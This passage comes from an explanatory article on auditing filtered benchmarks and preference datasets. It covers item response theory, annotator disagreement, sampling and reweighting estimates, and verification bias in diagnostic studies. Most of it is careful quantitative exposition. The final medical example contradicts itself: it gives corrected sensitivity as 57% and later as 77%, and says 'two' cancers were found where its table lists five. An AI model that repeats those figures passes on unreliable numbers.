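An adversarial filter could therefore help find contested items if people review what it collects. Without that review, the benchmark can penalize models for rejecting wrong answers and for siding with the majority on contested questions.

### Selecting items that separate models

*Benchmark²* (Qian, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses two criteria to shorten benchmarks. An item should discriminate, meaning it helps separate the models' scores. It should also be consistent with the expected ranking, meaning a larger model doesn't fail it when a smaller one from the same family succeeds. The team ran 11 models on 15 benchmarks and kept about 35% of the items.

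The shortened benchmarks ranked the models almost as the full ones did, with a Kendall's tau of 0.93, where 1 means an identical order. Random selection did nearly as well, at 0.91. Compared with random selection, the chosen items mainly widened the gaps between models and made the rankings change less when the team resampled the items. The best model's average score rose from 69.1% to 92.3%, while the weakest model's fell from 28.5% to 15.2%.

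Items on which good models reasonably differ do badly under the consistency rule. The rule counts inversions, cases in which a smaller model is right and a larger one from its family is wrong. An item's score is e^(−12 × inversion rate), and it must be above 0.15 to pass. The 11 models allow ten comparisons within families, so an item with one inversion passes with a score of 0.30, while an item with two fails with 0.09.

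If each model, regardless of size, independently has a 60% chance of matching the key on a contested item, only about 29% of such items would pass, compared with 84% of all items in the study. A contested item is more likely to pass if the larger models all match the key, so the rule favours questions on which those models agree.

Social IQA, which tests common-sense reasoning about social situations, had the lowest consistency score of the benchmarks. Its score of 0.23 corresponds to inversions in about 12% of comparisons, while a science benchmark called ARC scored 0.87, or about 1%. Qian and colleagues attribute Social IQA's low score to "inherent design issues". The cause could be faulty questions or questions with several reasonable answers, and the team did not have people check which. Their advice to prefer objective criteria is sensible for ranking models by skill, but applied to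 a test of values it would exclude much of what the test is meant to measure.

### Checking a model's flags against people

For *OenoBench*, Khudov had a panel of three models flag questions they could answer without the source text. Builders often want to remove such questions because they may test memory instead of reasoning. In a sample of 50 questions, the panel judged about 83% answerable without the source, but human reviewers with wine qualifications could answer only about 12%. Khudov kept all 1,601 flagged questions, which make up 49% of the final 3,266, and published the flags.

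Cohen's kappa between the panel and the reviewers was 0.007, which adds little to the main finding, the difference between their rates of 83% and 12%. With rates that far apart, kappa could not have exceeded about 0.05 even if the models had solved every question that the people solved.

The flags did show which questions were easy for models, but not which ones were easy for people. On average, the 16 configurations scored 32.6 points higher on the flagged questions than on the others, so dropping the flagged questions would have lowered the average score by about 16 points. Khudov's flags concerned what models know, not whether people disagree, but builders can check an "unclear" or "ambiguous" flag in the same way before they delete anything.

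### Item response theory

Psychologists developed item response theory to analyse exams. It estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's properties from the pattern of right and wrong answers. In the two-parameter version, the chance that a model with ability θ matches the key on an item is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

The difficulty, b, is the ability at which a model has a 50% chance of matching the key. The discrimination, a, measures how sharply that chance changes with ability. If b = 0 and a = 2, a model with ability 1 matches the key 88% of the time and a model with ability −1 does so 12% of the time. If a = 0.2, the figures are 55% and 45%, so the item barely separates the models. If a is negative, stronger models match the key less often than weaker ones.

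A negative value of a is the classic sign of a wrong key, since better models are more often marked wrong for giving the right answer. But a contested item can produce the same pattern. Suppose a panel voted 3–2 that a dinner guest should lie about a bad meal, and developers train their strongest models to favour honesty. Those models will reject the key more often than weaker ones do. An item with a wrong key could produce exactly the same pattern of right and wrong marks across models, and the formula would then give both items the same a and b. A near-zero a is also ambiguous, because the models may disagree about values or may just be guessing.

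Two of the items that Land and Bikel flagged show the problem. One has an incorrect key, which gives 14 as the total for a basketball player who scores 14 points in the first game and 4 in the second. The other has two defensible answers. A carriage ride costs $15 for the first paid hour, and "each hour after that is twice the cost". The three paid hours cost $75 if every later hour is $30, or $105 if the price keeps doubling. The key is $75, but most models answered $105.

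#### The 2026 audit

Land and Bikel ran 114 models on 20,986 items from seven benchmarks, four for judging responses and three for factual or mathematical knowledge. Removing ties and items that every generative model answered alike left 19,164. They used a four-parameter version of the formula, which adds a floor for the weakest models and a ceiling, d, for the strongest. They fitted each item once with d = 1, so that very able models always match the key, and once with d = 0, so that they never do. They flagged the items that fitted better with d = 0.

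This flagged 874 items. GPT-5.4 then reviewed arguments for and against each answer key, and classified 81% of the flagged items as mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the rest. Among the 200 items with the strongest flags, 95% were mislabelled, not counting subjective items, which were more common where the flags were weaker.

By GPT-5.4's count, the flags caught about 700 mislabelled or subjective items but missed about 550 others, or 3% of the unflagged items. GPT-5.4 isn't neutral, though, and Land and Bikel's manual review found that it sometimes endorsed an item's answer key when "subjective" would have been more accurate. Six sound, expert-written science questions were also flagged, apparently because weaker models guessed and stronger ones chose the same tempting wrong answer. Land and Bikel therefore treat a flag as a reason to review an item, not to relabel it.

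The audit also raises doubts about Skywork-Reward-V2's scores, because it covered four of the model's seven benchmarks. On the flagged preference items, the main eight-billion-parameter version matched the key 78% of the time, while similar reward models matched it 38% of the time. Land and Bikel suggest that the model may have been trained on benchmark items or tuned too closely to the benchmarks, but the answers alone can't prove either. Liu and colleagues had removed training pairs that overlapped with benchmark prompts. Still, the benchmark errors make the rise from 85.8 to 88.6 weaker evidence for reversing discarded labels.

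### Repeating the filter with another model

A builder can test how much a filter's decisions depend on the model behind it.

1. Run the filter on the full candidate pool and save every decision. Then run it again with the same model but a new random seed or a different order of responses, to measure how much the discard pile changes by chance.
2. Repeat the filter with a model from another family, adjusting the cutoff so that it discards about the same number of items.
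3. Compare the discard piles. Suppose that each filter discards 2,000 of 10,000 items and that 1,200 items are in both piles. Then 2,800 items are in at least one pile, and the overlap is 1,200/2,800, or 43%. If two runs of the same model overlap by 90%, most of the difference comes from the choice of model.
4. Draw 200 items at random from each of the two groups of 800 that only one filter discarded. Have at least five new annotators judge each item without seeing its label or the models' scores.
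5. Do the same for 200 items that both filters discarded and 200 that both kept.

If people mostly agree that the recorded labels are wrong on the items that only one filter discarded, that filter catches errors the other misses. If people are divided on those items, the choice of model determines which contested questions stay in the dataset. With 200 items per group, each estimated share has a margin of error of about seven percentage points. Collecting the 4,000 votes takes less than two weeks at the pace of Liu's annotators.

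The items that both filters discarded need checking because models from different families often learn from similar data and can share a bias. Liu and colleagues' comparison of filter models came close to this test, since it used models from different families and had people judge the results. But they did not report how much the discarded items overlapped or separately sample the pairs the filters disagreed on.

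## Sorting removed items into errors and real disagreement

### The case for filtering

A filter loses nothing of value when it discards votes from people who had no opinion. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that when people were asked the same political question months apart, many gave almost random answers. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes. People give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

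Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that annotators do the same when they rate model responses. One annotator rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to "Hello" three times, and gave it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. Annotators seem to make up other ratings on the spot from whatever comes to mind. One gave 87 and then 54 to the same neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

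Annotators can be inconsistent with themselves even on concrete tasks. In *How Reliable is AI-Generated Audio Description?* (2026), a study of AI-written narration for blind viewers, annotators tagged faults in 90 descriptions twice. On the Italian descriptions, kappa between the two passes was 0.66 for English-sounding phrasing but only 0.19 for "missing name". If people can't reproduce their own tags, a disagreement between two annotators is weak evidence that they hold different views.

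Unclear instructions are another cause. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) identifies five sources of annotation problems, based on a review of 132 publications and interviews with ten researchers. Three are close to the causes that Oesterling and colleagues separate: annotators' mistakes, vague instructions and different values. The other two are items that lack necessary information and annotators who are the wrong people to ask. If different values explain only a minority of the removed items, restoring all of them would mainly add noise, and a model trained on the vote shares would learn that noise as if it were a range of human values.

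Assuming that disagreement is error can be unfair to annotators, though. Harvey and colleagues cite research on annotation managers who treated all low-agreement work as error and refused to pay large numbers of annotators, although the tasks themselves probably caused the low agreement.

### A sorting procedure

An auditor should first set aside items with missing votes. In *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation*, Öhman, Koufakou and Diegoli (2026) studied three annotators' labels for 1,677 passages of Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea*. One annotator named an emotion in only 184 of the passages. A blank field is a missing vote, but it will show up as disagreement if the agreement score treats it as a judgment that the passage lacks emotion. The auditor can then sort the remaining items in five steps.

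1. Give each item to its original annotators again after a week or two, without showing them their first answers. Mix in some items that nobody disputed, to measure how often these people normally repeat themselves.
2. Give the item to a fresh panel of about ten.
3. Ask everyone for a one-sentence reason.
4. If the reasons point to a missing fact or a vague rule, supply it and ask another panel.
5. Classify the item by what changed.

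| What happens | Probable cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The odd one out withdraws the answer, and the fresh panel agrees | Mistake | Correct the label and restore the item |
| The original annotators switch back and forth, with thin reasons | No settled opinion | Keep the item out of training and report it separately |
| Answers converge once the item is repaired | Missing information or a vague rule | Restore the repaired item and keep the original on file |
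| The original annotators stand by their answers, but the fresh panel is nearly unanimous | The two panels differ | Compare who was on each |
| The original annotators stand by their answers, and the fresh panel also splits | Real disagreement | Restore the item with its vote shares |

#### Asking the same people again

To interpret the first step, suppose that a share s of the votes come from people with a settled view, who always repeat it, and that the rest are coin flips between two answers. The share of votes repeated is then r = s + (1 − s)/2, so s = 2r − 1. If annotators repeat 240 of 300 votes, r is 0.8, and about 60% of the votes came from settled views. Repeated votes on a single item are much weaker evidence of settled views, because three people flipping coins will repeat all three votes one time in eight.

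Both figures can mislead. Annotators who remember their first answers will look too consistent. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) warns of the opposite bias, because people doing repeated work can become careless or lower their standards when they are tired.

Few teams run this test. Harvey and colleagues cite a count in which only 56 of more than 80,000 language-processing papers reported it. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest a cheap version for new datasets, in which each annotator labels 5–8% of their items twice, with at least 20 other items in between. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeated items per annotator, and estimate that a 5% repeat rate would add $250 to a $5,000 project.

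#### Asking a fresh panel

In the earlier pool of 1,000 items, a unanimity rule with panels of three discards about 100 clear items, on which 95% of people agree, and 216 contested ones, on which 60% agree. Suppose ten new people judge each discarded item, and the auditor counts it as settled if at least eight give the same answer and as divided otherwise. About 99 of the clear items and 39 of the contested ones would count as settled. The other 178 would count as divided, and all but about one of them would be contested. A divided result is therefore good evidence of real disagreement, but more than a quarter of the items counted as settled would also be contested.

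Real disagreement often persists when more people label an item. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier project that collected 100 new labels for each of about 3,000 items with low original agreement, and people still disagreed on most of them.

#### Collecting reasons

Weber-Genzel and colleagues had four annotators read 500 pairs of sentences and judge whether the first made the second true, false or neither. Annotators could give more than one label per pair, each with a one-sentence reason. At least a month later, the same four judged whether each of the 1,933 reasons made sense for its label, without being told who had written it.

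The annotators failed to endorse 11% of their own reasons. On 37.6% of the items, at least one label lost the support of everyone who had given it, and the team counted that label as an error. Removing these errors raised Krippendorff's alpha from 0.35 to 0.50. The average item still had 1.50 different labels, down from 1.76, so most of the variety remained. The annotators saw one another's reasons during the second round, so some may have changed their minds because a colleague persuaded them, not because they noticed a mistake.

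Annotators' explanations also help to locate errors in preference data. Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, compared the labels in a public Anthropic dataset with the scores of eight reward models. Three new annotators then judged 160 of the pairs and explained their choices. When all eight models' scores and most of the new annotators contradicted the original label, the team attributed the conflict to plain mislabelling in 64% of cases. When the new annotators disagreed among themselves, that figure was only 2%, and the team mostly cited different criteria, different thresholds or questions of personal taste. Part of that gap follows from the method, since it is hard to call a label mistaken when three people can't agree on the right one. Still, a set of labels that every model's scores contradict, like Skywork's reversed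 pairs, probably contains far more errors than a set on which annotators are split.

#### Repairing the item

Repairing an item can remove what made it hard. "I read my daughter's diary because I was worried" would divide people less if the writer added that the daughter had talked about suicide. But a parent who asks an assistant about this may not know what the daughter has been saying. The repaired version is a new item that tests a different question, so the auditor should keep the original. If real users often leave out the same fact, the model has to respond without it.

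### What people disagree about

The figures that Xu and colleagues cite come from *Diverging Preferences* (2025), the most detailed study of disagreement in preference data. For this study, Zhang, Wang and colleagues obtained the individual votes for two datasets whose public versions had contained only combined labels.

MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of responses. Four annotators compared the responses in each pair and marked their preference as slight or significant, or declared a tie. Zhang and colleagues counted a pair as diverging if annotators preferred different responses, unless all the votes were ties or slight preferences. About 39% of pairs diverged. In HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs, three to five annotators scored each response separately, from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues treated a one-point gap between an annotator's scores for the two responses as a slight preference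 and a larger gap as a significant one. By this measure, 24% of pairs diverged. The original public release of HelpSteer2 had only about 10,000 pairs because its builders excluded those with high disagreement.

The two rates aren't directly comparable because the rating methods and panel sizes differed. A stricter count includes only pairs in which each response had at least one annotator who significantly preferred it. By that count, the order reverses, and HelpSteer2 has the higher rate, at 15% of pairs compared with 11% in MultiPref.

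The team developed a list of causes from 100 diverging pairs in each dataset. Three authors then independently coded 50 new pairs from each dataset and agreed moderately well (kappas of 0.59 and 0.58). A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecified request | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Length | 38% | 44% |
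| Response style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Response style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One response complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False or broken output | 14% | 24% |

#### Which causes make a hard case?

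Disagreements over underspecified requests are often the easiest to settle. One user wrote "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (PostgreSQL is a type of database). One response was a first-person description of a server, and the other was a command prompt. Both readings are sensible, and asking the user a short question would probably settle which one they meant.

Disputes over style can last as long as moral ones. Asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one model wrote 356 words and the other 53. If some readers always prefer the long answer and others the short one, the pair is contested under the definition used here. But the choice matters little, and a setting for answer length could satisfy both groups. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) uses "variation" instead of "disagreement" because "disagreement" suggests that such views can't all hold.

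Refusals are the hard cases that matter most for alignment. MultiPref includes a prompt for video game ideas about overthrowing the US government and another for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. A personal setting can't settle these cases, because the people or animals who might be harmed don't choose the setting. The table implies that refusals played a part in 20% to 45% of the diverging pairs in MultiPref, depending on how much the causes overlap. That is 8% to 18% of the whole dataset, compared with 1% to 2% of HelpSteer2.

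A filter that removed every diverging pair would therefore remove mostly disputes about length and layout, but it would also remove nearly all the disputes about refusals. A builder could reasonably drop the disputes about length and layout and keep those about refusals, but only after recording the cause of each dispute.

The table probably understates careless votes, since it has no row for annotators who clicked the wrong button. Its "errors" are mistakes in the models' responses, which annotators may miss or weigh differently. Almost any two responses differ in length or format, so a coder looking for the cause of a disagreement can find one even when an annotator misclicked. The study therefore gives good evidence that annotators had something to disagree about, but weaker evidence that they would disagree in the same way if asked again.

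### Removing inconsistent annotators

Ghafouri and colleagues tried to measure that second point in two datasets. In PRISM, people rated model responses on a 100-point scale, and some rated the same exchange more than once. The other dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (2026), in which 100 US annotators rated how harmful a set of prompts was, from 0 to 100.

The team looked for pairs of very similar items rated by the same person, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. In PluriHarms, 36% of such pairs were inconsistent. For PRISM, the figure is 20% (136 of 683 pairs) in the paper's main table but 55% (24,138 of 43,933) in an appendix that uses the same similarity threshold.

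The cutoff also affects the results. With a looser definition of "similar", 54% of PRISM pairs and 37% of PluriHarms pairs differed by 15 points or more. Requiring a gap of twice the annotator's own standard deviation instead lowered the figures to 21% and 15%.

The best evidence comes from 44 cases in PRISM where one person gave clearly different scores to identical responses. The team classified 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as preferences constructed on the spot. But 18 of the 44 were greetings and similar pleasantries. Only four involved value-laden questions, and the team classified none of those as non-attitudes. These cases support filtering out ratings of greetings, but they are weak evidence about moral disputes.

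PluriHarms has no repeated prompts, so to check whether annotators were consistent, the team used three pairs of prompts that it judged equivalent in meaning. Within these pairs, 17% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. That looks like a reaction to wording or a lapse of attention rather than a considered view.

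#### The 18.6% result

The paper's best-known result uses a different measure, which compares ratings across many prompts on one theme, such as self-harm or privacy:

inconsistency ratio = variance of a person's ratings within a theme / variance expected from equally many of that person's ratings drawn at random

A ratio near 1 means that an annotator's ratings vary as much within a theme as across all themes, which the team interprets as a sign of weak or absent preferences. When the team removed the annotators with high ratios, the majority label (harmful or not) flipped for 18.6% of prompts. The paper also reports that average ratings shifted by more than 13 points.

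The 13.19 points are the gap between the more consistent half of the annotators and the less consistent half. If the halves are equal in size, the overall average is midway between them, so removing one half changes the average by only about 6.6 points. Filtering at the median is also severe. The ratios varied smoothly, with no separate cluster of bad annotators, so there is no natural cutoff.

In simulations described in an appendix, labels flipped for 17 prompts when panels of five were drawn only from the consistent half of annotators, and for 11 when they were drawn only from the inconsistent half. Drawing panels from any subset of annotators will flip some close calls, so these counts need to be compared with the count for a randomly chosen half.

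#### Is this removal a selection effect?

The ratio can penalise annotators for distinguishing between prompts on the same theme. Suppose one annotator rates every prompt about drugs 80 and every prompt about money 20. The ratings don't vary within a theme, so the ratio is 0. Another annotator gives 20 to a question about avoiding an overdose and 80 to one about spiking a drink, and separates the questions about money in the same way, so the ratio is about 1. The filter would remove the second annotator even if both could repeat every rating a month later.

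The annotators with high ratios were also more permissive, with a correlation of −0.65 between the ratio and the average harm rating. Removing them creates a selection effect, because whether a rating is kept depends partly on the annotator's views. The filter doesn't appear to exclude a particular demographic group, since age, politics and other traits barely predicted the ratio. It could still be a good filter if the permissive ratings are mostly careless, but the ratio alone can't establish that. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is an open question whether such filtering improves reward models.

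*PluriHarms* reports that predictions tailored to individual annotators were significantly more accurate than predictions based on consensus. That would not happen if the disagreement were pure noise, although some of the gain may come from annotators who use the top or bottom of the scale more often.

A safer filter would discount individual votes instead of whole annotators. If an annotator contradicts an earlier answer to the same question, the builders can discount that answer and keep the rest of the annotator's work. This requires repeated questions, and neither dataset was designed to include many. The filter would also miss annotators who consistently interpret a question differently from everyone else, as Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge. For example, someone who always reads "helpful" as "informative" would pass every repeat test.

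### Modelling competence and group differences together

Most datasets have no repeated items. Statisticians have long worked around the lack of repeats by estimating each annotator's reliability from how often they agree with others. That approach assumes each item has one true answer, so it gives a lower reliability score to anyone in a minority with a different view.

Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, relax the assumption by giving each group of annotators its own true answer. Let T be the answer of an annotator's group on an item, and let θ be the annotator's competence, the chance of making a real attempt. The chance that the annotator gives answer a is

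P(a) = θ × [1 if a = T, otherwise 0] + (1 − θ) × ξ(a)

where ξ(a) is how often the annotator gives a when not trying. If θ is 0.8 and the annotator otherwise picks evenly between two answers, the group's answer comes up 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 90% of the time. NUTMEG estimates the competence of every annotator and the answers of every group together, choosing the values that best explain all the votes.

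The team tested NUTMEG on simulated votes, where the truth is known. The simulation had 150 annotators, a fifth of them in a minority group, and 500 items with five votes each. NUTMEG's estimates of annotator competence correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE, a similar method that does not model groups. As the groups disagreed on more items, the older methods got steadily worse at recovering the minority's answers, while NUTMEG still recovered most of them.

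NUTMEG needs enough votes from each group. In one test, five votes per item gave 92% accuracy for a minority that made up 30% of the annotators, but a 10% minority would have needed more than 15. With five votes drawn at random, 59% of items would have no vote from a 10% minority. NUTMEG also overestimated disagreement between groups when it was very rare and underestimated it when it was very common.

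On real data, the team grouped annotators by gender, age, race or education. Classifiers trained on NUTMEG's labels predicted each group's judgments of politeness better than classifiers trained on majority votes or on the raw votes. For offensiveness, there was no significant difference. Many of the offensiveness items divided people over questions such as whether a friendly remark with a swear word is offensive, and the team concluded that these disagreements didn't match the demographic groups.

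That second result shows that NUTMEG is limited on hard cases, because it assumes that all competent members of a group agree. If a question splits every group evenly, the model has to treat half of the sincere answers as failures to try, much as a majority vote would. It can recover disagreement between known groups, but recovering disagreement within a group still requires repeat votes and written reasons.

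### The same verdict for different reasons

Some disagreement does not appear among the removed items, because annotators can give the same label for different reasons. *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023) asked annotators to explain their labels for sentence pairs and found differing interpretations behind the same label in about 13% of its data.

In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) studied moral judgments using 500 items from ETHICS, a dataset whose builders had already filtered it by agreement. Three people judged each item and gave a reason, as did Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2. The people agreed with one another on 88% of the verdicts, and each model matched the human majority 88% to 89% of the time.

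Reasons matched far less often. For everyday moral questions, annotators could select any of ten principles, such as avoiding harm or keeping promises. Overlap was the number of principles both parties chose divided by the number either chose. It averaged 0.42 between two people and 0.35 between a person and a model. On questions of duty, the figures were 0.27 and 0.24. Overlap between people was already low, so the models account for only a small part of the mismatch.

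The models differed from people in a consistent direction. In one item, somebody is asked about paying cash at a toll booth and replies, "No because I stole this car." Everyone rejected the excuse, but two of the three people called it irrelevant to the duty to pay, while all three models called it morally wrong. Across the questions about duty, people most often chose "irrelevant" (38%), and the models most often chose "morally wrong" (57%). Some of this difference may come from how people and models understood the options, and a model's stated reason may not be what produced its answer. There were also only five human judges, all with a similar Central European background.

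Annotators who agree on one case for different reasons can disagree on the next. If the driver had said "No because I borrowed this car", an annotator who thought the theft was irrelevant to the toll would still reject the excuse, but one who had objected only to the theft might accept it. An agreement filter would keep the stolen-car version and might discard the borrowed-car version, although the same difference of opinion lies behind both. Builders can look for such hidden disputes by changing one fact in a sample of retained items and asking the same annotators to judge them again.

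## Estimating the full-pool score from a sample of removed items

Sorting the removed items by cause shows which ones should have been kept, but not how a model would have scored on the full pool. An auditor with access to the removed items can estimate that score by running the model on a random sample of them. Without such a sample, the model's results on the retained items are consistent with a wide range of full-pool scores.

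### Worst-case bounds

In the example of 1,000 items, the model gets 725 of the 800 retained items right, and the filter removed the other 200. If the model would have got all 200 wrong, its full-pool score is 72.5%. If it would have got all of them right, the score is 92.5%. The economist Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, derives bounds of this kind for missing data in general. The full-pool score S is a weighted average:

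S = (1 − w) × s + w × q

Here w is the share of items removed, s is the score on the retained items and q is the score on the removed ones. Only q is unknown, and it must lie between 0 and 1, so the range for the full-pool score S always has width w. A dataset ten times as large would still have a range of 20 points, because the same filter would remove the same share of items.

The statisticians Cochran, Mosteller and Tukey suggested a worst-case analysis for surveys in 1954. Cochran later decided that the bounds were too wide to be useful, and by Manski's account the formal study of such bounds began only in 1989. Researchers more often assume that the missing data resemble the observed data. In the example, this means setting q equal to s, which returns the published 90.6%. Manski considers this assumption rarely credible outside an ideal randomised experiment.

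Milder assumptions narrow the range but don't give a single score. If the model does no better on the removed items than on the retained ones, the upper limit falls to 90.6%. If it also gets at least half of the removed items right, the lower limit rises to 82.5%. The first assumption is easy to defend for an agreement filter. The second would fail for a model that consistently gives the minority answer.

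The bounds do little to help rank models. The second model in the example gets 719 retained items right, so its range is 71.9% to 91.9%. That is almost the same as the first model's range, although the second model does better on the full pool.

### Sampling the discard pile

More labels on the retained items would not narrow these bounds. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves a similar result for searches that select documents for human review. Even if reviewers label every document the search returned, their labels would be the same whether none or all of the excluded documents were relevant, so those labels can't usefully bound what the search missed. The same argument applies to contested items removed by a filter, so the auditor has to label some of the removed items.

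Lawyers searching large collections for evidence already read a random sample of the unreviewed documents to estimate elusion, the share of those documents that are relevant. According to *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021), a sample of 2,399 gives a margin of error of two percentage points. A benchmark auditor can often use a much smaller sample, because an error in the estimate for the removed items affects the full-pool score only in proportion to their share of the pool.

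Suppose the auditor draws 50 of the 200 removed items at random and the model gets 30 of them right. The estimated full-pool score is

0.725 + 0.2 × (30/50) = 84.5%

The 725 correct answers are a complete count, so they add no sampling error. Each sampled item is right with probability q and has a variance of q(1 − q), so the average of n such items has a variance of q(1 − q)/n. Multiplying that average by w multiplies its variance by w²:

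Var(S) = w² × q(1 − q)/n

The standard error is therefore 0.2 × √(0.6 × 0.4/50), or about 1.4 points, and the 95% margin is 1.96 times that, or 2.7 points. Sampling 50 items narrows the 20-point range to between 81.8% and 87.2%, which excludes the published score. The margin is slightly too wide because the auditor has seen a quarter of the removed items. The finite-population correction multiplies the variance by (200 − 50)/(200 − 1), which reduces the margin to 2.4 points.

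To choose a sample size for a desired margin m, the auditor can rearrange the formula:

n = (1.96 × w/m)² × q(1 − q)

Nobody knows q in advance, so the table uses q = 0.5, which gives the largest sample that could be necessary. The table also ignores the finite-population correction.

| Share of the pool removed | Sample for a 2-point margin | Sample for a 1-point margin |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25 | 97 |
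| 20% | 97 | 385 |
| 35% | 295 | 1,177 |
| 50% | 601 | 2,401 |

Comparing two models takes more sampled items than estimating one model's score. The second model leads by 2.4 points on the full pool, but with 50 sampled items the margin of error on that lead would be about three points even after the correction, assuming the two models' errors are unrelated. With only 200 removed items, the auditor should run both models on all of them.

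#### Errors in the discard pile

Some sampled items may be broken, with garbled text or no possible answer. The auditor should exclude broken items from both the sample and the pool. If 10 of the 50 sampled items are broken, about 40 of the 200 removed items probably are too, which leaves a pool of 960. If the model gets 24 of the other 40 sampled items right, or 60%, the estimate becomes (725 + 0.6 × 160)/960, or 85.5%. If the builders recorded why they removed each item, the auditor can draw a separate sample for each reason, which keeps defective items apart from those removed over disagreements.

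A sample can also support the builders' belief that their filter removed only errors. Suppose an auditor checks a random sample of 60 of the 200 removed items and finds none that are contested. If nine or more of the 200 were contested, a sample of that size would miss them all less than 5% of the time, so the auditor can be 95% confident that at most eight are. When many items were removed, the "rule of three" gives a quick estimate of this limit. If a random sample of n items contains no contested ones, the contested share of all removed items is probably below 3/n.

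Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari say such limits hold under two conditions. First, the audit labels must be correct. A real panel can agree on a contested item by luck, so the true limit is somewhat higher. Second, the filter must be fixed before anyone looks at the audit labels. Builders who revise the filter after reading the sample need a fresh sample to test the new version.

#### Adding an LLM judge

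If human grading is expensive, an LLM judge can grade a large share of the removed items while people grade a small random sample to measure the judge's bias. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the formula for this method, known as prediction-powered inference. The estimate is the judge's average score minus its average error on the human-graded sample.

Suppose the judge accepts 70% of a model's answers to 10,000 discarded items. On another 200 discarded items, it accepts 142 answers and people accept 120, so its acceptance rate is 11 points too high. Subtracting 11 points from 70% gives a corrected estimate of 59%. If the judge and the people disagree on 15% of those 200 answers, the margin of error is about 5 points, compared with 7 for the 200 human grades alone.

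The gain from using the judge depends on how often it agrees with people, which is a problem for contested items. In the Skywork-Reward-V2 paper, LLMs matched only 63% of the verified labels on subjective pairs. A judge that disagreed with people that often would widen the margin of error to about 8 points. The estimate would still be unbiased, but the auditor would do better without the judge.

### Inverse-probability weighting

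Sometimes builders remove items at known rates. Suppose a pool has 500 questions about family life and 500 about politics, and the builders keep a random 80% of the family questions and 40% of the political ones. A model gets 380 of the 400 remaining family questions and 140 of the 200 remaining political questions right, for a score of 86.7%.

Inverse-probability weighting gives each retained item a weight of 1/π, where π is its chance of being kept. A family question counts as 1/0.8 = 1.25 items and a political question as 1/0.4 = 2.5. The corrected score is (380 × 1.25 + 140 × 2.5)/1,000, or 82.5%. This works because π × 1/π = 1, so each item in the full pool counts, on average, as one item.

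The sample of 50 discarded items can be weighted the same way. Every retained item was certain to be counted, so its weight is 1. Each discarded item had a one-in-four chance of entering the sample, so its weight is 4. The total is 725 + 30 × 4 = 845, the same estimate as before.

The method requires the builders' choices to be random within each group and every kind of item to have some chance of being kept. Statisticians call the second condition positivity. *Using inverse probability of censoring weighting to estimate hypothetical estimands*, which concerns patients who leave clinical trials, describes two ways it can fail. In a practical violation, a kind of case happens to be absent from a small sample, and more data may help. In a structural violation, that kind of case can never appear, so even a larger sample would contain no similar cases to reweight. If the chance of being kept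 is close to zero, a single item can greatly change the estimate. For example, if the builders keep one political question in 50, each retained question counts as 50, so one wrong answer lowers the model's estimated score on a pool of 1,000 by five percentage points.

A strict agreement threshold violates, by design, the requirement that every item have some chance of being kept. If three annotators must all agree, an item with a 2–1 vote has no chance of being kept, and its weight would be 1/0. A few contested items do get 3–0 votes and are kept. An item that divides people 60 to 40 has a 28% chance of a unanimous vote and would need a weight of about 3.6, but the auditor can't tell it from a clear item.

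### Partial verification in medicine

Doctors have the same problem when only some patients receive the definitive test. In an example from *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008), 500 people have a scan for cancer. Most of those with abnormal scans have a biopsy, but few of the others do.

| Scan result | People | Biopsies | Cancers found | Estimated cancers in the whole group |
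|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among people who had biopsies, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. It correctly cleared 35 of the 60 people without cancer, a specificity of 58%. In 1983, Begg and Greenes proposed a correction that applies the cancer rate among the biopsied people in each row to everyone in that row. With this correction, shown in the last column, sensitivity falls to 67 of 117, or 57%, and specificity rises to 91%.

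The correction assumes that, among people with the same scan result, the decision to have a biopsy is unrelated to whether they have cancer. It would fail if doctors also ordered biopsies because of worrying symptoms that the analysis left out.

The corrected sensitivity can also be very unstable, because each person with a normal scan and a biopsy stands for ten people. If the 40 biopsies had found one cancer instead of two, the corrected sensitivity would have been 87% instead of 77%, and with none it would have been 100%. Cronin and Vickers point to a study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%, although a single missed case would have lowered it to 70%. The estimate is more stable when the counts are larger. In a study of heart scans with 32 missed cases, the corrected sensitivity was 65%, and it would have been 68% with 25 missed cases or 62% with 40.

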